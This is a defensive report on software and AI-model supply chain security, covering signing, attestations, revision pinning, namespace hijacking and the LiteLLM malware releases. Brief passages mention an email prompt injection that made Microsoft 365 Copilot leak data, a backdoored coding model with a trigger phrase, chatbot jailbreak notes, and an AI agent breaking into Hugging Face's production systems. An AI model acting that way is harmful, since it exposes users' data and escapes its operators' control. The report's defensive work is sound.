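| Build 1 | The publisher provides a record of how it built the package | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
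| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code being built | Makes it hard for malicious code in a build to forge the record or affect another build |

Level 3 rules out the kind of shared cache that the Ultralytics attacker apparently used. None of the three levels requires anyone to review the source code. SLSA has a separate set of levels for that, the highest of which requires review by two people.

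PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. Publishers sign them through Sigstore, and PyPI checks that the signer's identity matches the project's Trusted Publisher before it accepts the upload. Each attestation records which repository and workflow sent the file. PyPI already checks this during Trusted Publishing, but the attestation lets users verify it without relying on PyPI. When PyPI introduced attestations, its standard installer, pip, didn't check them, so users had to run a separate tool.

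An attestation for a model can list the training data and code, which is useful if a problem is discovered later. In Maruseac's example, a company withdraws a dataset and uses the attestations to find every model trained on it. But an outsider can't confirm the list by repeating the training, since a second run produces different weights.

### Testing the checks on LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM signed its container images with a stored key in October. A user who checked the malicious image against LiteLLM's public key would have found a valid signature from LiteLLM's own pipeline. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the attack, reports that the pipeline built the release from a repository the attacker had created, while the official source for that version contained no malicious files.

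LiteLLM has since switched to keyless signing, and its release notes now list the identity users should expect. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes for 4 December, gives the verification command. The command accepts an image only if the certificate names the file `release.yml` on the main branch of LiteLLM's `project-releaser` repository and GitHub confirmed that identity.

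This rule would probably have accepted the October release too because, according to Jensen and Wang, the attacker changed the release repository itself. If the change was on the main branch and the workflow kept its name, the certificate would have looked the same as a genuine release's. A rule that expected LiteLLM's main source repository would have rejected genuine releases as well, because the workflow that signs them is in a different repository.

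A more detailed attestation might have exposed the attack. SLSA's format can list everything the build downloaded, including source code from other repositories. If the list had included the attacker's repository, a rule that allowed only LiteLLM's own repositories would have rejected the release. But the completeness of this list is only best-effort under SLSA, even at level 3. GitHub's standard tool for creating attestations records the repository that contains the workflow, but not what the workflow later downloads.

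It is unclear whether version 1.107.0 had an attestation on PyPI. LiteLLM had planned to add attestations after the March attack, and PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub creates them by default. An attestation from that tool would have correctly named LiteLLM's release workflow, which would have reassured anyone who checked it.

Comparing the package with the public source works better. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's code on GitHub. One build file had an extra line, `data = "cook"`, that appears in no public LiteLLM commit. The line made the build tool copy the contents of a folder called `cook` into the wheels, the ready-to-install files that most users download. The folder was missing from the source archive, so the extra line was the only visible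 sign of the attack there. In the wheels, the attack was visible as three extra files.

The comparison is hard to automate. Four other files differed harmlessly from the public source, and genuine LiteLLM releases contain the same differences. The version's official tag wasn't a reliable reference either, because the code it pointed to gave the version number as 1.108.0 and the package matched a later commit. A tool that rejected every mismatch would have rejected the good releases too, and users would soon have switched it off. LiteLLM and other publishers could make this check much more useful by releasing exactly what is in the tagged source.

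The March attack was easier to detect because the attackers bypassed the release pipeline. A rule that required an attestation from the project's workflow would have rejected what they published, but LiteLLM didn't offer attestations at the time. In the table, "caught" means that the check would have rejected the malicious version, assuming that LiteLLM had offered attestations and users had applied each rule.

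| User's check | March versions | October version |
|---|---|---|
| The official container image has a valid signature | No malicious image to check | Missed |
| The package comes from the project's release workflow | Caught | Probably missed |
| The build used only the project's own repositories | Caught | Caught only if the attestation listed every source |
| The wheel's Python files match the public source | Caught | Caught |
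| A maintainer has also signed with a key kept outside GitHub | Caught | Caught, unless the maintainer signed without looking |

The release workflow check is still worth having, because direct uploads with stolen tokens are common, but publishers shouldn't overstate what it does. At LiteLLM, the attacker used stolen accounts to run the trusted workflow and publish a malicious package. Yet in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai writes that with its own use of Trusted Publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The post also advises users to unpack a wheel and compare it with the tagged source, which would have caught both attacks.

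The last row of the table describes the strongest defence for a project that releases through GitHub. If users' machines had required a second signature from LiteLLM's office device, the attacker couldn't have removed that requirement through GitHub. Adding the second signature takes as much time as manual approval, so it would suit stable versions better than daily development builds.

### How many publishers sign

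*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS project's software on 4 April 2025. A separate specification followed in June so that developers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python. Some early users had already adopted a test version of the format, which caused compatibility problems when the stable version came out.

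NVIDIA began signing models before the launch, and has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signing. The signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that a user has the files NVIDIA published, but not that they match the files Meta released.

Google's model hub, Kaggle, has worked with the OMS project to build signing into its upload tool, so users don't have to do anything extra. Kaggle then verifies the signature itself.

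Hugging Face matters more because it is much larger. It lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository with a personal key, and marks those changes as verified. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, as IBM has done for its Granite models since version 4.0 in October 2025, but users then have to download the signature and run the check themselves. In July 2026 Maruseac still listed adoption by model hubs among the remaining work, along with support in PyTorch and in programs such as Ollama that download models automatically.

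LiteLLM introduced keyless signing for its releases on 15 November 2026, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Signing is still uncommon among Python packages. By PyPI's count, about one in six uploads in 2025 came with an attestation. Registries can raise that share quickly by requiring signatures. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires one on every release.

### Signatures that nobody checks

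The number of signatures doesn't show how many users verify them. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which publishers manage their own keys. In May 2023, it examined three years of these signatures and found that only 36% of the keys could be used for any meaningful check. Many of the others weren't on the main public key servers, so users had no practical way to get them. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures that month.

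Sigstore solves the problem of missing keys, but users still need to know which identity to expect. Few people know that BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM, or that its releases come from a repository called `project-releaser`. Attackers can also choose convincing names. Maruseac mentions several Hugging Face accounts that published Llama models, only one of which belonged to Meta. The others belonged to security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name isn't enough to identify a publisher.

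Software can handle much of this. An installer could remember the identity that signed a project's earlier releases and warn the user if it changes. A company can keep one list of accepted publishers for all its staff, which CoSAI calls a deployment policy. However, legitimate changes also cause warnings. Anyone who checked LiteLLM's images had to update their rule twice in 23 days, first for the new key and then for keyless signing. If such changes are frequent, users will learn to accept them without thinking.

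Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for users who verify the signature themselves and know whose it should be, although CoSAI writes that signing means the risk is "completely eliminated". A hub can verify models for its users and display a badge, as NVIDIA does with its "Signed" label, but users who rely on the badge are trusting the hub again. It would be safer for the program that loads the model to check the signature and stop if the check fails. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar frameworks will do this.

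Signatures can still protect people who never check them. Security companies examine new packages, and a missing or unexpected signature gives them a reason to look more closely. If one of these companies notices a problem, it can alert everyone else. This works best if the project signs every release, because otherwise a missing signature isn't suspicious.

### Dependence on central services

Keyless signing requires trusting several organisations. If someone took over Sigstore's certificate authority, they could issue certificates in any publisher's name. The false certificates should appear in the public log, but only a publisher that watches the log would notice. Many projects depend even more on GitHub, because it stores the source, runs the build and vouches for the identity of the pipeline.

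An outage is less of a worry. It can delay a release, but users can normally still verify existing signatures offline because the signature file includes proof of the log entry. Privacy may matter more to some publishers, because the public log can reveal a signer's e-mail address or show that a company has signed something it hasn't yet announced.

Organisations that object to these risks can run a private copy of Sigstore or use OMS with their own certificates, but they then have to protect the servers or private keys themselves. A small project is more likely to lose a key than Sigstore is to issue a false certificate, so keyless signing is the better default for most maintainers.

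### The cost of hashing large weights

To verify a model, a computer has to read every byte of the files it checks. The Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131.43 GB. If one processor core can hash 500 MB a second, the check takes about four and a half minutes, about a quarter of the time needed to download the model at one gigabit a second.

OMS can reduce the time further because its manifest has a separate hash for each file, so a program can check several files at once. If the same model were split into eight equal files and checked on eight cores, it would take about 33 seconds, provided the disk could supply the data fast enough. CoSAI suggests hashing very large files in sections for the same reason. A user who needs only the safetensors version of a model can also skip the hashes of other versions in the repository.

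The time verification takes matters more to an operator who starts new servers many times a day. CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it, since someone could change the files in between. Maruseac describes a way of verifying less often, where the operator verifies the model once and then keeps it in storage that nobody can modify. This is reasonable if the storage is read-only for everyone who might tamper with it, including the accounts that automated jobs use.

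## Versioning and correcting published models

A signature covers only the files a publisher signed. The publisher may later fix a template, replace the weights or transfer the model to another company, so users need to know which files they are running and whether anyone has found a fault in them.

### Branches, commits and pinning

Hugging Face keeps each model in Git, a version-control system. Git records every change as a commit, identified by a hash that depends on the contents of all the files and on the earlier commits. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a series. Publishers can also attach a tag, such as `v1.0`, to a commit. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library's loading commands accept a branch, tag or commit hash as the `revision` and default to the `main` branch.

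Suppose a company's program loads a model with `from_pretrained("example-lab/chat-7b")`. On Monday, the repository's `main` branch points to commit `a41f09c`. On Wednesday, the lab rewrites the chat template, and `main` moves to commit `c87e2d5`.

| Revision in the command | Files on Monday | Files on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| None, or `main` | a41f09c | c87e2d5 |
| The tag `v1.0` | a41f09c | a41f09c, unless someone has moved the tag |
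| The full hash of Monday's commit | a41f09c | a41f09c |

A server the company starts on Thursday formats conversations differently from one it started on Monday, even though the company hasn't edited its program. If it adds servers automatically when traffic rises, servers using both formats may handle customer requests at the same time.

Pinning the commit hash prevents this. A tag is weaker because its owner, or an attacker with the owner's access, can move it, as happened with Trivy. Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, has a rule (*B615*) that flags any Hugging Face download not pinned to a commit, even if it's pinned to a tag. The hash must be complete, since Hugging Face doesn't accept the seven-character short form that programmers often use.

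Loading a model usually takes several downloads, and a branch could be updated to a new commit between them. A forum reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision a user requests from the exact commit it resolves to. The two are the same when the user pins a commit hash.

A pin covers a model's small files as well as its weights, and even a small file can do a lot of damage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let an attacker take over a user's machine through one malicious field in a configuration file, even when the user had switched off custom code. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 in March. Until then, a malicious change to a model's configuration could compromise users who followed `main`, but not those who had already checked and pinned the model.

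Pinning does not fully control which files a user loads. An adapter's configuration usually names its base model, so someone who pins only the adapter may still load the newest version of the base. Users also depend on Hugging Face to return the right files for a given hash. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that it tampered with public models. Checking a publisher's signature would protect users if a future intruder tampered with a model.

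### Names that someone else can register

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the account name and upload a different model at the same address.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes tests by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers looked through the models that Google's cloud service Vertex AI offered for direct installation and found several whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own computer. When Vertex AI installed it, they gained access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they got the permissions of the server hosting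 the model. They removed the malicious code after each test.

They also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reusable names. Some projects used these names as defaults, so anyone who ran those projects without choosing a model would have loaded whatever was published under the default name.

Users are more likely to notice a deleted model than a transferred one. The load command for a deleted model fails until someone takes the name. When a model is transferred to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the model still loads. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without seeing any interruption.

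The problem had already come up in 2023, when researchers at another security company showed that they could take over `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the `ai-forever` account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* reports Hugging Face's reply that it already had a mechanism to retire popular names. The mechanism had missed `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face blocked by hand after the report. The Information reported that the automatic rule covered only the most popular models and that staff had to retire other names manually.

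Two years later Unit 42 could still register abandoned names, so the mechanism left gaps. The clearest change after Unit 42's report came from Google, which now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. This protects Vertex AI customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face officially advises pinning a revision. If an attacker creates a new repository at the old address, it won't contain the pinned commit, so the download will fail. An attacker could make the download succeed by copying the original repository's whole history, but the pinned hash would then retrieve the original files. A failed download can still stop a service, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend that companies scan important models and keep their own copies.

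The simplest remedy would be never to make a used name available again, but this could lock out people with a good claim to one. In May 2025, Kastner (2025) asked in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* whether the Debian organisation on Hugging Face really belonged to the Debian Linux project. Hugging Face transferred the name to the project on request. A hub could retire every name that has had public downloads and still let staff reassign one to an owner who proves a claim to it. This would give staff some extra work but leave far fewer names open to attackers.

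### Look-alikes and the conversion bot

Attackers who don't control a trusted name can still fool users with a similar one. In May 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` and added instructions to run a script that installed malware. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker inflated the numbers, since 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The repository's popularity was clearly a poor sign of who had published it. Hugging Face has since removed it.

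Pinning does not protect against a look-alike repository, because the user pins the wrong model from the start. The safest way to find the real one is through a link on the developer's website.

Repository owners may also accept a malicious change because it comes from a trusted account. Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle files to safetensors, and an official bot proposes the converted file to the model's owner. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public model. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the service opened pickle files with PyTorch's ordinary loader, so a malicious model could run code inside it. The bot's access token was in the same environment. An attacker who stole it could have proposed changes to any repository on the hub in the bot's name, or altered other people's models during conversion.

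HiddenLayer got a malicious model through the live service but didn't take the token. It said someone else might already have compromised the service. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The bot made the only outside proposal that Google had accepted for one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that this model had been compromised.

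The converter code that Hugging Face now publishes opens files in PyTorch's restricted mode. If PyTorch is up to date, this mode blocks the method HiddenLayer used. The converter code contains no explanation for the change, so the change may not have been a response to HiddenLayer's report.

The conversion code also compares every array in the new file with the original before it proposes the change. This comparison wouldn't help if malicious code were running in the same program, because that code could replace the comparison with one that always passes. HiddenLayer replaced a file-size check in this way. Owners can get a reliable answer by repeating the comparison on a separate machine. Conversion to safetensors shouldn't change any of the numbers, so this is one of the few cases where a reviewer can fully check a proposed change to weights.

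### Four ways to correct a model

A developer who finds a fault in a released model can change a small file, replace the weights, publish a new version or add a warning to the model card (the page that describes the model). Each option reaches different users.

| Correction | Who gets it without doing anything | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New template or tokenizer in the same repository | Anyone who loads `main` | The model's answers may change without notice |
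| New weights in the same repository | Anyone who loads `main` | Earlier tests may no longer describe the model |
| New version in a separate repository | Nobody | Users have to hear about it and move |
| Warning on the model card | Nobody, since the model stays the same | People who have already downloaded the model may never see it |

Small mistakes in templates and tokenizers are common because they are easy to make and hard to notice. In January 2025 Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found several in Microsoft's Phi-4. The tokenizer's settings had the wrong marker for the end of an answer, and the template always added the marker that opens the assistant's turn, even when a developer was preparing training data that shouldn't include it. Unsloth described the errors in a blog post and published corrected copies. Microsoft adopted the fixes in its own repository some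 days later, and until then users who downloaded the official version got the uncorrected one.

Moonshot AI handled a similar problem more openly. Four days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, it updated the tokenizer and fixed a template error that broke conversations in which the model used tools more than once. Three days later it changed the template again, along with the default system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives if the user gives none. It listed each change by date on the model card, so a user who had pinned the first release could see what had changed and decide whether to update. Changing the default system prompt can alter a model's behaviour in ordinary use, so that update needed more testing than a simple repair would.

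After DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, users found that the model sometimes put stray Chinese characters into English text and code. On 22 September DeepSeek released a new version, V3.1-Terminus, in a separate repository and announced that it mixed languages less often. Customers of DeepSeek's online service got the new version automatically, but people who ran the old weights had to read the announcement and download several hundred gigabytes again.

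DeepSeek also warned in the model card for V3.1-Terminus that one group of weights didn't follow its intended number format, and said it would correct this in a later release. A warning was reasonable because the model still worked, and replacing the files would have made every user download them again.

Developers need to find the cause of a fault before they choose a correction, because it is sometimes in the program rather than the model. In November 2025 DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp had arranged some data in the wrong order, which could make answers worse. The weights were fine, so retraining wouldn't have helped. Users who had based their own loading code on the demonstration had to repair it themselves.

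Users who pin a model to a specific commit don't get these corrections automatically. They can set up a webhook, an automatic message that Hugging Face sends when a repository changes. They can then test the new commit before adopting it. This takes more work than following `main`, but it keeps an untested template out of production.

### What version names tell users

Most publishers keep poorer records than Moonshot. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's version name nor its documentation.

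Hugging Face has no official numbering system for models, and Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 naming practices among publishers. In ordinary software, a change from version 1 to version 2 usually means that users' programs may stop working, while a change from 1.1 to 1.2 means that they should keep working. Model publishers use similar numbers without following this convention. Major versions had more types of change on average (31, compared with 10 for minor versions), but when Ajibode and colleagues sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no significant difference in the kinds of change. Users therefore can't assume that a minor update is safe.

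Training data is even harder to trace. Only 15.6% of the releases included information about it in their repositories. If a developer withdraws a dataset because it contains private or poisoned text, most users can't tell whether their model was trained on it.

Tags could help, but publishers rarely use them. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) examined more than 200,000 commits and 1,200 tagged releases from over 50,000 models, roughly one release for every 170 commits. Releases tended to contain larger updates, especially to documentation. Both studies predate most models in use today and include many small personal projects, so large labs may do better than these averages.

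Even a small change to a model's weights can improve its answers in one subject and worsen them in another. A better version number would still not show users how the model's behaviour has changed. They would learn more from a short list of tests that the developer ran before and after the change, which they could repeat on their own copies.

### Copies that keep the fault

A developer can delete a model from the hub but can't delete or change the copies on other people's machines. Those copies keep working because the weights run without contacting the developer and nothing in the file makes them expire.

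Many users run quantized versions of a model, with weights rounded to save memory, or versions fine-tuned for a particular task, rather than the original files. The 52,227 models in Ajibode and colleagues' study came from 299 base models, an average of about 175 per base model. If one of those base models had a fault, its developer could correct only the original repository, and publishers of the derived models would have to correct theirs separately.

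Converted copies of a model can also have faults that the original doesn't. In January 2026, users of GGUF copies of Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash found that the model repeated itself and gave poor answers. Z.ai's own weights needed no correction, but the conversion had recorded the wrong formula for choosing which few of the model's specialised parts process each piece of text. llama.cpp's developers fixed the software, and Unsloth rebuilt its copies and asked users to download them again.

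A corrected chat template is much easier to pass on to derived models than corrected weights. The publisher of a fine-tuned model can copy the new template in a minute. GGUF files contain the template, however, so their users must download a new file or tell llama.cpp to use a separate template. When the weights change, the publisher of a quantized version has to repeat the conversion, and the publisher of a fine-tuned model has to repeat the training, which they may no longer have the data or money to do.

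A warning on the original model's card may also be missing from the card that most users read. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from which. They found that model cards became shorter with each generation and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

Ajibode and colleagues found that only 17% of derived models stated in their names how the publisher had modified the base. Hugging Face can show a model's descendants if their publishers have declared the base model, which gives the base model's developer a list of people to contact. The list misses undeclared copies, and some publishers on it will have stopped maintaining their models.

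Fine-tuning may preserve a fault in the original model, weaken it, or hide it in ordinary use while leaving it in place for unusual prompts. The original model's developer can't tell which has happened, so someone has to test each model derived from it.

### Whether a behaviour should get a CVE

An ordinary advisory can cover a fault in a loader by listing the affected versions and a fix. The right response to a harmful behaviour in the weights is less obvious. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, tested as a coding assistant, wrote insecure code in 19% of its answers to neutral requests. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of training.

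A company that uses the model to write code would want to know about this, and a CVE is the notice its security team is most likely to see. A public identifier would also let researchers, developers and governments refer to the same problem.

The CVE programme's rules have no separate category for AI. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A product built on a model can meet that definition. In June 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot received CVE-2025-32711 because an attacker could send an e-mail that made the assistant leak a company's data. As the vendor, Microsoft could fix the flaw in its own service.

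DeepSeek-R1's behaviour fits the definition poorly because no attacker has to do anything, the insecure code appears in only some answers, and there is no corrected version to install. If a higher rate of bad answers were enough for a CVE, almost every model could receive hundreds. The CVE programme would also have to decide how much higher the rate must be.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates vulnerability disclosure between researchers and vendors. Its 2020 paper by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The paper considered learning methods separately from individual trained models. This distinction is useful because a flaw in a common method may affect thousands of products, while a flaw in one set of weights has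 an identifiable publisher.

CERT/CC also publishes its own vulnerability notes, which can describe a problem that nobody has fixed. In a 2020 note, it warned that attackers could make almost any classifier trained by the usual method give wrong answers. In another, from April 2025, it described two ways to get around the safety rules of chatbots from several companies. Such notes suit weaknesses shared by many models, but a scanner can't use them to tell an operator which installed model is affected.

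Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI needs a wider system than the one for software vulnerabilities. They make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report, which records the model version, the steps to reproduce the problem, the policy it violates and how often it occurs.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
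- A coordination centre should pass reports to every developer whose model may have the same flaw.

The last proposal matters most for open weights, because the people who need a report include publishers of derived models who are unknown to the original developer. It is also the hardest to carry out, because a private report sent to hundreds of publishers wouldn't stay private for long. The centre would often have to publish the report before most of them had corrected their models.

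Adoption has been partial. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and required entrants to submit them in a fixed, machine-readable format. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne published a legal promise that its customers can adopt to cover AI research. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to report serious incidents to the authorities. That duty covers actual harm, so it may not cover a researcher's finding that a model might cause harm.

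A CVE makes sense when an attacker can use a specific trigger in a specific set of weights. For a coding model with a hidden trigger phrase, like the one described earlier, the record could list the phrase and the commit hashes of the affected files. Scanners would have to look up models as well as packages, and they would find only exact copies. But the owner of a fine-tuned version could test it with the published phrase in seconds.

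For a general tendency such as the one in DeepSeek-R1, a flaw report with the test prompts and measured rates would be more useful than a severity score. Anyone who runs a descendant of the model could repeat the test and compare their results with the reported rates. The developer should put the report on the model card and list the affected commits, so that people who have pinned a commit can check whether it is affected.

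## Withdrawing a bad release and limiting the damage

Maintainers who find malware in a release have to act within minutes because automated jobs keep installing the release, whereas developers who find a fault in a model can usually take a few days to choose a correction. LiteLLM's maintainers withdrew malicious versions in March and October 2026, and they published enough detail to compare the two responses.

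### The steps of a response

A full response has eight steps:

1. Detect the release and confirm that it is malicious.
2. Block downloads on every channel and lock the accounts that can publish.
3. Tell users which versions are affected and between which hours.
4. Save evidence, including the malicious files, build logs and account logs.
5. Revoke every credential the attacker could have reached.
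6. Publish a list of clean versions with their hashes.
7. Resume releases.
8. Publish the cause.

Several of these steps can happen at once, but maintainers should copy the malicious files before deleting them, because researchers need the copies to work out what the malware steals. Maintainers should also revoke credentials before resuming releases, or the attacker may be able to publish again.

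After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases for six days. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM worked with Google's Mandiant team to trace the attack and replaced its maintainers' accounts. It also removed about 6,000 open branches to make attacks through branches harder. That didn't help in October, when the attacker created new branches. Jensen and Wang were ready to release again on 23 October, two days after the second attack. They had traced the whole attack by then, so the shorter pause was reasonable.

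### Noticing the malware

People noticed the March malware because a bug made it copy itself endlessly, which crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro (2026). One user, Callum McMahon, investigated with Anthropic's Claude. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the transcript in which Claude checked a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated container and confirmed that it contained the malicious code. Claude also gave McMahon the address of PyPI's security team.

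The October malware had no such bug. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report it, in a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Reporting an ordinary vulnerability in public would help attackers, but the attacker behind a malicious release already knows about it, and a public warning may reach users before the maintainers can respond.

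LiteLLM learned of the October release shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 1 hour and 20 minutes after its publication. In March, the first user report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Although LiteLLM had rebuilt its whole release pipeline between the two attacks, it took about as long to learn of the October release as a user had taken to report the March one.

A simple program outside the release pipeline could have raised the alarm faster by comparing the versions on PyPI with the team's planned releases and phoning someone if it found an extra one. It would have caught both attacks within minutes, provided someone was available to answer at 4:40 a.m. Projects can also watch for new web domains that resemble their own. The October malware sent stolen data to `litellm.dev`, which resembles LiteLLM's real domain, `litellm.ai`. Someone had registered the look-alike on 13 October, eight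 days before the release. The March malware had also used a look-alike, `litellm.cloud`, so LiteLLM had reason to watch for another.

### Yanking, deleting and quarantining a package

PyPI has three ways to withdraw a package, and they protect users to different degrees.

| Action | Effect on new installations | Reversible | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yank a release | Installers skip it unless the user requests that exact version | Yes | An ordinary bug |
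| Delete a release | Nobody can install it from PyPI | No | Confirmed malware, once someone has saved a copy |
| Quarantine a project | Nobody can install any version from PyPI | Yes, by PyPI's administrators | Suspected malware |

Yanking is not enough when a release contains malware, because installers still fetch a yanked version if a lockfile requests it by its exact number. Suppose a developer created a lockfile at noon on 21 October that recorded LiteLLM 1.107.0. If LiteLLM had only yanked that version, every later installation from the lockfile would still have fetched it, and the hash would have matched.

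PyPI (2024) designed quarantine to close this gap. An administrator can lift a quarantine if the report is wrong, so PyPI can act on a suspicion without destroying anything. But quarantine also blocks the good versions. On 24 March HackerNoon (2026) reported that no version of LiteLLM was available for download. A company that needed to rebuild a server that afternoon couldn't get even an old, clean version from PyPI. Such a block is acceptable for a few hours. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the bad releases by 16:00 UTC, so PyPI could then lift the block.

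### Container images and mirrors

Blocking a package on PyPI has no effect on container images, which come from other registries and already contain the installed package. In October the compromised pipeline attached the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` to malicious images on Docker Hub and to three separate malicious images in GitHub's registry. LiteLLM had to remove all of them, and anyone who had built their own image on top of one had to rebuild it.

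Removing an image also doesn't stop containers that are already running. A server started from `latest` at noon still had the malware at midnight unless somebody replaced the container. Tags are a poor way to find these containers because `latest` soon points to a clean image again. The image's digest, a hash of its contents, stays the same, and for the compromised main LiteLLM image it begins with 1bbcb144.

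Many companies install packages from a mirror, a local copy of PyPI. A mirror that copied version 1.107.0 before PyPI blocked it could go on supplying it afterwards. Since August 2025, mirrors and installers have been able to check automatically whether a project on PyPI is in quarantine (PyPI, 2025). But the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* lets package indexes support only some statuses. The status also covers the whole project and returns to normal once PyPI has deleted the bad release and lifted the quarantine, so a mirror that checks only after that will not detect the problem from the status. Its operator should search for the malicious version by number and delete it, then clear any build caches that might hold a copy.

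### How long each channel was exposed in October

The package appeared on PyPI at 11:39:51 UTC on 21 October, and the images followed seven minutes later. The exposure lasts from publication to removal.

| Channel | Published | Blocked or removed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39:51 | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46:56 | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46:56 | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

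LiteLLM got the package blocked on PyPI less than half an hour after noticing it. In March, PyPI had needed 1 hour and 12 minutes from the first user report. Jensen and Wang explain that Docker Hub took 57 minutes longer than PyPI because the team had to wake the people who had access. Blocking both at the same time would have cut the exposure on Docker Hub by more than a third, to 1 hour and 36 minutes.

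LiteLLM's strict limits on who could reach the registry were sensible protection against a malicious upload, but they also slowed its removal. A project can easily avoid this delay by listing every channel it publishes to and giving at least two people, ideally in different time zones, the means to block each one. These people don't need the right to publish.

### What 49,000 downloads means

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, using public records of PyPI traffic. The number of infected machines may be higher or lower, because a build server that reinstalls its packages for each of 300 jobs adds 300 downloads, while a company with 300 servers behind one mirror may add only one. The count also excludes the container images, which users downloaded from other registries.

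A download count also doesn't show what the malware could reach. It might have run in a temporary test job that held no secrets, or on a gateway with keys for a dozen AI services.

The download count is more useful for comparing the two attacks. In March PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. In October the rate was about 475 a minute, roughly 40% lower. More users may have pinned their versions or set a cooldown by then. But Wiz and PyPI may not have counted downloads the same way, and the attacks happened at different times of day, so the lower rate is weak evidence that users' habits had improved.

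### Why removal doesn't end the incident

Removing a release from PyPI does not delete the copies already on users' machines. The October version of LiteLLM installed three files in the folder where Python keeps its packages: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. Python reads `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py` automatically whenever it starts. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, call these two files startup hooks. The malware therefore ran whenever the user started any Python program, even if they never opened LiteLLM.

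The obvious repair, replacing the bad version with `pip install`, is therefore risky. The installer pip is itself a Python program, so running it starts the malware again. The user has to delete the files with ordinary system commands first.

On Linux and macOS the malware also started a background process. Singh found that every hour this process looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, stole credentials again and ran whatever code the server supplied. The GitHub account no longer exists, so the process can't find its server. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that a machine that connected earlier may already have received more malware. Nobody can say in advance what that would be or where to look for it.

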